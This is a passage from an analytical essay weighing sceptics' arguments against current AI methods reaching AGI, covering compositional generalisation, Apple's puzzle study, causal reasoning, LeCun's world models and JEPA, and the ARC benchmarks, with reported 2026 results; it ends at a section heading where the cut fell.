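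The "jump" test was harsh in that the networks started with no language, so they had little evidence that jumping was the same sort of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Eight of them raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but they improved gradually with more examples, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would have needed hardly any. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised a different objection, that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

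In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised in many environments with similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they tried this by training a standard network on a long stream of small invented languages. For each language, the network saw a few worked examples and had to interpret new combinations. The meanings then changed, so memorising the old ones didn't help. The network did as well as human participants on the same kind of task, and sometimes better. Both the network and the participants beat GPT-4, according to Devitt's press release for New York University.

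This result weakens the premise that continuing with current methods will not produce the missing ability. The network needed only different training, with no built-in symbols or new architecture. A sceptic can rightly say that the training was itself the new idea and that Lake and Baroni designed it for exactly this skill, but the idea was quite modest and arrived within six years. Lake and Baroni also compared seven models, and the purely symbolic ones were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match what people did, which gives a reason to doubt that people work by strict rules.

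### Marcus's case for symbols

Gary Marcus has argued for more than 25 years that networks need symbolic machinery. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed networks that learn to copy binary numbers. A network trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, fails on odd numbers because it was never trained to output 1 as the last digit. A person would infer the rule "the output equals the input", where the input is a variable that can stand for any number. SCAN's "twice" is the same kind of rule, since it applies to any verb.

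His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) extended the criticism to deep learning's need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer, and its difficulty with hierarchical structure and causation. AI Impacts cites the paper for six of the eight inside view arguments on its list, so much of the sceptical case of 2019 comes from this one source. Marcus proposed keeping neural networks as part of neurosymbolic hybrids, in which the networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs do the planning and reasoning.

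In the 2026 essay *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus bases the case on two experiments, one by Apple on written puzzles and one at Tufts University on a simulated robot.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They used puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river.

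On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. Near the point of failure they also began to write less reasoning, though they were well short of their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the correct algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. This finding bears most directly on Marcus's argument, because a symbolic program can easily follow a given rule.

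The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who wrote most of it with Claude Opus. It raised three objections, and they turned out to have very different strengths:

- **Output length.** A long solution may not fit in the space a model has for its answer. But by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, and the models failed well before that. Lawsen's fallback is that models cut long answers short by choice, and some did write that they were stopping to save space. Shojaee and colleagues found, however, that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40 of 255.
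- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river puzzle has no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. They pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, where 11 crossings are enough.
- **Use of code.** When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that running one tells us nothing about reasoning.

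Marcus dismisses Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. The reply did contain errors, but Apple changed its experiment because of the reply's point about the river.

Random slips could also explain part of the sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the chance of a slip on each move stays constant, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of finishing. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with five disks would succeed 43% of the time with eight and 3% with ten. The real drop was steeper, and it remained when Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick its most probable token, so random slips cannot be the whole explanation. Familiarity seems to matter too. Claude could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but not a river puzzle of 11, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that its training data included few large river puzzles.

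### Planning with the names removed

Later models do much better at this kind of task, even without tools. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with a 2026 model) compared language models with classical planners, which are symbolic programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The test used 360 new planning problems in eight domains, and some of the block-stacking problems had hundreds of blocks. A separate program checked every plan.

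They ran a second version in which random strings replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck". This resembles the "jump" test, because renaming the symbols should not affect a system that works purely by rule.

| System | Problems solved, normal names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
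| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

R1, one of the models in Apple's experiment, solved about 41% fewer problems when random names replaced the meaningful ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped with those. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved only seven fewer problems across them. It also used much more reasoning when the names were random, so it still depends somewhat on meaning. This evidence suggests that current systems have most of the ability to apply rules to unfamiliar symbols, and that the remaining gap has shrunk quickly between generations of models.

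The classical planners kept some advantages. They solved about twice as many planetary rover problems as Gemini did. They typically need only seconds on one processor core, and they are still far ahead at finding the shortest plan.

### The Tufts robot

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot play the Tower of Hanoi, with blocks for disks and marked areas for pegs. They compared a hybrid system with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The VLA was π0, an open model from 2024, which they trained further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking a block, none of which showed a game. It inferred symbolic rules from them, used a classical planner to choose the moves, and used small neural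 networks to produce the movements.

| Task (success rate) | Hybrid | VLA alone | VLA given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, new to all systems | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, against more than a day and a half for each VLA, and roughly an eightieth of the energy.

Marcus reads this as the Apple result over again, with networks that can handle small puzzles but not the general rule. The last column of the table makes that reading doubtful for three blocks. If a lack of planning had been the problem, a correct plan should have helped, and that VLA did not finish a single game. Duggan and colleagues themselves put most of the failures down to clumsy execution, such as missed grasps. Simple arithmetic agrees with them. Three blocks take seven moves, and a robot that completes each move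 87% of the time would complete all seven about 38% of the time, close to the 34% they observed. (The moves did not really fail independently, so this is only a rough check.)

The four-block result supports Marcus better. If each move succeeded 87% of the time, all fifteen would succeed about 12% of the time, but the VLA never completed the game. Both VLAs began as if playing the three-block game, carrying the first block to the right when it belonged in the middle. One did so even though its instructions gave the correct place in words it had seen in training. As with "jump twice", it failed to recombine parts it already knew.

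It is less clear how far this applies to networks in general. Duggan and colleagues also showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal and asked it for a plan, and 84% of its plans were optimal. They consider this unreliable because the other 16% were invalid, but it shows that GPT-5 can usually plan this task. VLAs also improve with more practice. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's success on a set of long simulated tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. Those tasks differ from the Tower of Hanoi, so the same training might not have enabled π0 to solve it.

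Other hybrids have done well this year. *SkipVLA* (2026) added classical planning to two newer VLAs on a real robot. This improved their success on all three tasks and cut energy use by 52% for one and 29% for the other. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that fairly small models with symbolic search beat larger models that chose actions directly. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found that symbolic search did much better than direct planning by models that read images, including on the Tower of Hanoi.

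### Whether tool use proves the sceptics right

LLMs that run code or submit proofs to Lean are arguably already hybrids of neural networks and symbolic tools. If Marcus's claim is that the best systems will combine the two in this way, he has largely been right. The critics who told him that bigger networks would make symbols unnecessary were wrong about how people would use those networks.

But this version of the claim does not describe an obstacle to AGI, because developers connected LLMs to existing programming languages and proof checkers without having to redesign the network. The hybrid argument supports a long wait only if the symbolic part has to be something nobody yet knows how to build, such as rules and variables inside the network itself, or a planner that works in any situation.

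Marcus comes close to saying this. He grants that the Tufts system is purpose-built and says he wants a general system that can work out which symbolic structure an occasion needs. In the Tufts hybrid, people labelled the demonstrations and chose the planner. An LLM that writes a new program for each problem is closer to what he describes. Marcus finds Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, impressive, but says it makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted.

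Shojaee and colleagues offer the best argument against relying on tools. They say that a model that cannot follow a long series of steps is unlikely to write complex code or coordinate several tools correctly. This was a reasonable prediction in 2025, but the Riemann proof is strong evidence against it. The proof runs to millions of lines of Lean, and the model had to supply the steps itself because Lean could only reject faulty ones.

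Work whose rules nobody has written down, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible, is harder for current methods. A program or proof checker helps only after someone has turned the problem into symbols. Hybrid systems have the same difficulty, so it is not a reason to prefer them over current methods.

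## Causes, physical experience and world models

People know many things that nobody has written down as rules, such as what will happen if they lean on a shelf or double a price. Many sceptics think a system can't acquire this knowledge by predicting text. Some say such a system would lack an understanding of causes, and others say it would lack physical experience. LeCun says it would lack a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

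### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association covers what we can infer from one observation about another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. It is written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* in cases where we see *x*. Intervention covers what happens if we act, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and is written P(*y* | do(*x*)). Counterfactuals cover what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

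Suppose a school offers 100 pupils an optional revision class. Fifty attend, and 40 of them pass the exam. Of the 50 who stay away, 10 pass. The class may raise every pupil's chance of passing from 20% to 80%. But it may also teach nothing. Half of the pupils might be motivated and sure to pass, and the other half sure to fail. If 40 of the motivated pupils and 10 of the others attended, the records would be the same.

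| | If the class works | If only motivation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate among pupils who chose to attend | 80% | 80% |
| Pass rate among pupils who stayed away | 20% | 20% |
| Pass rate if every pupil has to attend | 80% | 50% |
| Pass rate if the school cancels the class | 20% | 50% |

A head teacher considering whether to make the class compulsory can't decide from these records, and records of a million pupils in the same proportions would be no more help. Pearl claims that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". Recording each pupil's motivation would help, because the school could then compare equally motivated pupils. But the school would need grounds from outside the records for believing that motivation is the only other thing that matters. The simplest solution is to draw lots to decide who attends.

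Even that experiment would leave some questions open, such as how likely it is that a pupil who missed the class and failed would have passed with it. Suppose the experiment confirms that the class raises the pass rate from 20% to 80%. That result fits two possibilities. If the class never harms anyone, then out of every 100 pupils, 60 pass only if they take it, 20 pass either way and 20 fail either way. Of the 80 who fail without the class, 60 would have passed with it, so the pupil's chance would have been 75%. If the class instead helps those 80 and confuses the 20 who would have passed without it, her chance would have been 100%.

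Pearl concluded that machine learning was limited to association and could not be the basis of human-level AI. His argument that more work on the same methods won't help is unusually strong because it rests on a mathematical result rather than a list of failures.

### What text and experiments add

The mathematical result concerns a learner whose data are passive records, like the school's, but text can also describe interventions. A report of a drug trial describes what happened after doctors gave the drug to people chosen at random, so a network that learns to predict such reports picks up facts about interventions. Pearl conceded this to his co-author Mackenzie (2023) in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, saying that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said it could reason about a prisoner facing a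 firing squad but would need prompting from scratch for a vaccination problem with the same structure. He was still arguing in a 2026 podcast interview, Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that AGI needs breakthroughs in causal reasoning that more data and computing power cannot supply.

Reinforcement learning also gives a system experience of acting. Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths" because, he said, a chess program learns the results of its own moves but can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried or about two actions combined. His claim about untried moves seems too strong, since chess networks routinely evaluate positions that they didn't encounter in training.

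A system might also learn how to experiment from passive data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with small artificial systems of five variables, A to E. A network learned to imitate an expert who changed each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose the best way to raise a particular variable. D never affected E in training, but in the test it had the strongest effect on E, and the network could run its own experiments. The network discovered the new link and chose nearly the best actions, matching the expert more closely than it matched any strategy based on correlations. A language model trained only to predict text could also pick up such strategies from a few examples with explanations. Passive training is therefore enough to teach the method, provided the system can intervene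 after training, as current coding agents do when they change one line of a program and run it again.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can find causes by experiment. Each agent was given a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. It had 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. The causal role of each control was assigned at random, so agents could not rely on knowledge from books. To succeed, an agent had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and also explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. When asked specific causal questions instead, several models answered nearly all of them correctly.

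The best model, Astra, often overcame misleading correlations, the problem in Pearl's argument. It found a working fix in 61% of cases where a hidden factor made a harmless signal look like the cause, and in 56% of cases where the correlation pointed the wrong way. Its rate fell to 6% when the loss had two independent causes and both needed fixing. This failure is close to Pearl's complaint about combining actions, although Astra succeeded in 61% of cases where two controls had to work together. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. This looks more like poor experimental planning than an inability to get beyond correlation.

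The evidence on counterfactuals is older and less favourable. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of formal counterfactual questions on which LLMs did little better than chance.

### The octopus and the Othello board

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that knows nothing of English or life on land taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a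 system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they take to be the link between words and what speakers use them to communicate.

As Lampinen and colleagues point out, this argument is about the causal structure of the world behind language. Many worlds could produce the same small talk, just as two explanations fitted the school's records. But the octopus listened to only two people, while an LLM is trained on what hikers, hunters and biologists write about bears, and each further kind of text rules out more of the worlds that could have produced it. LLMs give sensible advice about bears. Someone who accepts this but still denies that they understand it is making a claim about what a system is like inside, the kind of claim that AI Impacts set aside. The argument also applies only to training on form alone, and many current models learn from images and from running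 code as well.

Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether they represent what their training sequences describe. Transformer describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the representation to choose its moves.

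In a later experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through New York until the networks could give directions almost flawlessly. But the map the researchers reconstructed from a network's behaviour was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets, and the networks performed worse when forced to take detours. Othello has 64 squares and strict rules, which may make its board much easier to recover than a city map. Together the experiments show that a network can learn a model of the world that produced its training sequences by predicting them, but that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a good model.

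### LeCun's case

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what there is to learn. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) compares the data used to train an LLM with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. An LLM trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has received about 58 times as much, which LeCun rounds to 50.

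By July 2026 LeCun had changed the comparison, estimating the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, as reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The Decoder gives this lower total for the child alongside the old rate of 20 megabytes a second, but that rate would produce a total about ten times higher. A total of 10¹⁴ bytes would need a rate of about two megabytes a second.

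Neither version proves much, because bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, while a page of text contains what its writer thought worth recording. Children born blind also grow up generally intelligent, so vision can't be essential, although they still have touch, hearing and movement. LeCun himself notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so developers have plenty of ordinary video. The more important part of his case is his claim that current methods can't learn enough from it.

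LeCun points to physical skills as evidence. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, a comparison that goes back at least to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), and a 10-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes. LeCun calls this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that tasks people find hard, such as playing board games, are often easier for computers than things any small child can do. Moravec thought this was because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, but very little time to work on abstract reasoning.

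In the same 2024 slides, LeCun argued that LLMs were doomed because small errors compound over a long answer. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but models that check their work can recover. The slides also included a list of things LLMs were not good for, such as reasoning, mathematics and using tools, which is now badly out of date. LeCun now says that systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure LLMs, and he calls this process a primitive form of search.

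### Predicting the gist

LeCun's more durable argument is about what a system should predict. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why predicting the next item works for text but not for video. A language model can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is limited. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most of the detail in the next video frame, such as how each leaf moves, is also unpredictable. A network that has to predict every pixel may waste capacity on such details, or blend the possible futures into a blur.

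LeCun's answer is to predict only the gist, as scientists do. The ideal gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking a single molecule. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, tries to find such summaries automatically. Training goes as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. An encoder does the same for what happened next.
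3. A predictor takes the representation of the present, together with any action someone took, and guesses the representation of the future. An extra variable can stand for whatever the present leaves undetermined.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to the actual representation.

If the encoders produce the same numbers for every scene, the prediction is always perfect, but the network has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. One of his methods for preventing it adds penalties when one of these numbers stops varying from scene to scene, or when two of them carry the same information.

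To act, the system encodes the present scene and the goal, then uses the predictor to estimate the results of different sequences of actions. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun wants to stack such models so that, for a trip to Paris, a high level plans large steps, such as getting to the airport, and lower levels work out how to hail a taxi.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while LeCun was there, gives some support to the design. A robot using it moved unfamiliar objects. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating video took about four minutes. The drawback is that the model's predictions are lists of numbers, so a person can't tell what it has predicted just by looking at them.

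### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop these ideas. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product or research results of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

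The most substantial result so far is a proof by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, that a version of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, up to a simple change of coordinates. This holds if the variables follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the training data explore the possible states evenly. They also tested the model on video of a simulated robot arm (*Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof*, Tech Times, 2026). It recovered the joint angles almost perfectly when the arm moved through all its positions evenly, scoring about 0.95 out of 1, but never scored above 0.5 when the arm moved in pursuit of goals. This is a serious limitation because people and working robots spend most of their time pursuing goals. A benchmark from LeCun's group in the same week also showed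 that current models of this kind are brittle.

Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that in September the co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still in a research phase and had no product or timetable to announce. Nobody has yet shown that JEPA does something important that scaled-up generative models can't, though a company less than a year old could hardly have settled the question.

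### Cars, robots and learned simulators

The usual reply to the driving comparison is that the teenager has been learning for 17 years. At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, that is 68,000 hours of watching things move, and the 20 hours of lessons add about 0.03%. LeCun would agree, since he argues that this watching gave the teenager a world model. The disagreement is over whether pre-training on text, images and video can give a machine one too.

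Driverless cars have become ordinary in some places. Waymo, Google's sister company, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo still works only in chosen areas, so LeCun can say that no car yet drives everywhere a person could.

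Waymo also shows how differently machines and people learn. Transformer compares the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, plus billions in simulation, with the 50 hours of supervised driving a learner in Florida needs. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in that time, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. Not all of that distance was necessary for learning, since the cars were mostly carrying passengers or looking for them. Even so, while the taxis are good evidence that machines can drive, they are poor evidence that machines can learn to drive as people do.

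Robots that handle objects are further behind. Picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. The roboticist Martin Hebert considers this much more complex than predicting the next word, according to AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). But a shortage of data could also explain why AI is better at proving theorems than at loading dishwashers. The internet is full of text but has very little recorded experience of hands at work, so companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. If that shortage is the main problem, robots will improve as recordings accumulate, without any new ideas. Robot models have improved greatly with extra practice in simulation, which fits this explanation, though simulated objects are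 easier to handle than real ones.

Generative models have also got further with video than LeCun's argument suggests. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. It generates up to a minute of video that stays consistent as the camera moves, and it improves with more computing power. This is close to the approach LeCun says doesn't work that well. But a video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. World Labs itself has said that one of its earlier models, like Google's Genie 3, shows what a viewer would see rather than what is there. Looking at the videos can't settle the matter, so the test should be whether robots that plan with such simulators succeed in the real world.

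### Whether general intelligence needs hands

If AGI has to do plumbing, as AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI requires, then robotics is an obstacle by definition, and a large one. If AGI only has to match people at intellectual tasks, the sceptic must also assume that a system without physical experience will fail at some of those tasks. Hawking is a weaker counterexample to that assumption than Chen and Belkin's essay implies, because he had an able body until he was about 20.

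This premise is plausible for tasks such as designing a hinge or diagnosing a leaking washing machine over the phone, but seems much less plausible for law, programming or mathematics, where systems with no bodies already do expert work. LeCun is also partly pursuing a different goal, which he calls "advanced machine intelligence", meaning the intelligence that people and animals share. He objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. A machine could have much less of this shared intelligence than a cat and still do most desk work.

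## Learning from few examples and learning after training

Someone who joins an accounting firm learns its way of doing things from a few examples and still knows it a year later. Sceptics doubt that current AI systems can do either. The first ability depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The second requires continual learning, which is lasting learning after the main training has ended. A system could have one without the other. It might learn a rule from three examples but lose it when the session ends, or keep learning for years but need a million examples each time.

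### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. When LeCun compared text with a child's eyesight, he used a figure of 10¹³ training tokens for an LLM. That is about 7.5 trillion words, or about 90,000 to 310,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of 12.

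The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the LLM learns much more from its text than one language. No 12-year-old knows tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. Defenders of current methods often add that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training before the child was born, but the genome is too small for this to explain much. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, some 27,000 times less than the LLM's text, and only part of that concerns the brain. Evolution could still pass on a good way of learning in so little space, and this is what the sceptics think machines lack.

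### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet made efficiency the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). On this view, intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. A simplified version of the formula is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

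Priors are the part of the solution that a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that would solve the task. Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill, but the first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent at that task, because its priors and experience add up to 0.5 and the second's add up to 1.

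Generalisation difficulty measures how far a test departs from the practice examples. Suppose a learner sees in practice that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". If −0.1 is a "yes" in the test, that rule fails, and the learner has to handle a case that the practice examples didn't determine. If the simplest rule also works on the test, the difficulty is zero and success earns no credit.

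A chess program that has practised on millions of games therefore has great skill but, by this measure, little intelligence. LLMs also fare better under this definition than under raw word counts, because text unrelated to a task doesn't count as experience of it. Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet instead proposed a test that needs very little prior knowledge and gives very little practice.

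He did not present this as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. A slow learner that already has most skills could still get much of the way to AGI, though its slowness would matter for tasks that are new or come with few examples.

### The ARC puzzles

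Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. One public puzzle shows several pairs of grids. Each left-hand grid has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The right-hand grid is identical except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce its partner. Most people see within a few seconds that the rule is to fill the enclosed areas with yellow. The puzzle requires a notion of inside and outside, but no language or schooling.

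People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle. LeGris, Vong and colleagues found in 2024 that people solved an average of 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of a harder public set.

Machines did poorly on these puzzles for five years. In 2020 the best of 913 teams in a competition solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. During the 2024 competition the top score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests. Leading teams used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, scored above 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

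This history supports the sceptics who call reasoning training a missing step. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its latest test, reports that LLMs with only pre-training still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles, however large they are.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made each puzzle combine several rules. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning competition score as 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% in late 2025, at $2.20 a puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original puzzles.

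Competitors have to run their systems offline, so they can't use the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winner's December score as 91.25%. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so some of this ability evidently doesn't depend on training on internet text.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most games take people a few minutes.

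The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs. If a reference human finished the level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², with at most a small bonus for beating the human. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. When ARC Prize says that humans solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The reference human is the middle finisher on each level, so many ordinary people would score well below 100%.

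When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, up from 0.43% for its predecessor of three months earlier. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. Memory was part of the problem, because the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and kept only what it had written in its replies. OpenAI ran Sol again, keeping its reasoning and summarising older material when space ran short, and the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

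| Model, 2026 | Model keeps only its own notes | Software also keeps its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score with notes alone, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning kept, cost about $19,000 to run on the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 a game. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Higher reasoning effort often lowered the cost, because Astra planned better and made fewer moves. With notes alone, it cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort.

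Sceptics can still ask how much these models had practised on similar tasks. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained them on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each digit in a grid, although the prompt hadn't said which colours the digits stood for. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are designed to be unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder, but developers can still train models on invented games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Guanghan Ning's Witness, another private set of puzzle games. On a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

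This matters under Chollet's formula because practice on similar games belongs in the denominator, and counting moves in a new game leaves it out. But the practical claim that AI systems cannot learn an unfamiliar task from a little experience has become hard to defend for tasks that, like these games, take only minutes to learn. In March the best system scored 0.5%, and by September another was finishing nearly everything in fewer moves than people. Whether AI systems can learn larger skills, such as driving, from a little experience remains an open question.

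### Why new training overwrites old skills

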